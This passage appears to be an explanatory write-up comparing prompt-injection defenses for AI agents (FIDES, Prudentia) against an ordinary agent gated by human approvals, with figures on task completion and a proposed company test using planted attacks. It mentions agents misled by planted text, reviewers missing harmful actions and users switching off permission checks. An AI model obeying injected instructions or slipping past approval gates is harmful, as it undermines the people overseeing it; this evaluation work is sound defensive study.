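Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests were unfair to designs like FIDES because they counted a task as lost if the protected agent would have needed a person's approval, but let the unprotected agent do anything without asking. Many companies require approval for an ordinary agent's consequential actions. When the researchers applied that requirement using o3-mini, a 2025 model, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks without help, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own design, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Over all the tasks they completed, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals and FIDES about 19.

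On some simple browser jobs with planted attacks, Prudentia maintained separation without needing any approvals. It finished at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, which the planted text often distracted.

These comparisons assume that a person stops every harmful action, but reviewers in the studies missed some. The assumption favours the ordinary agent most, because its safety depends entirely on human approval. A fairer test would use real reviewers for every design, run all the designs on the same model and tasks, and adapt the attacks to each one. It would report task completion at several levels of human help, as well as wrongful refusals, staff time, waiting time and running costs.

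A company can do much of this with its own work. It could take 200 old support requests, add some attacks and some honest but unusual cases, such as a supplier that really has changed banks, and run them through each design on a test copy of its systems. Staff who know how the original requests ended should judge the results, because a ticket may be closed without the customer getting what they needed. The company also has to check how often people bypass the controls in normal use. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. A comparison that ignores such sessions overstates both the delay that gates cause and the protection they give.
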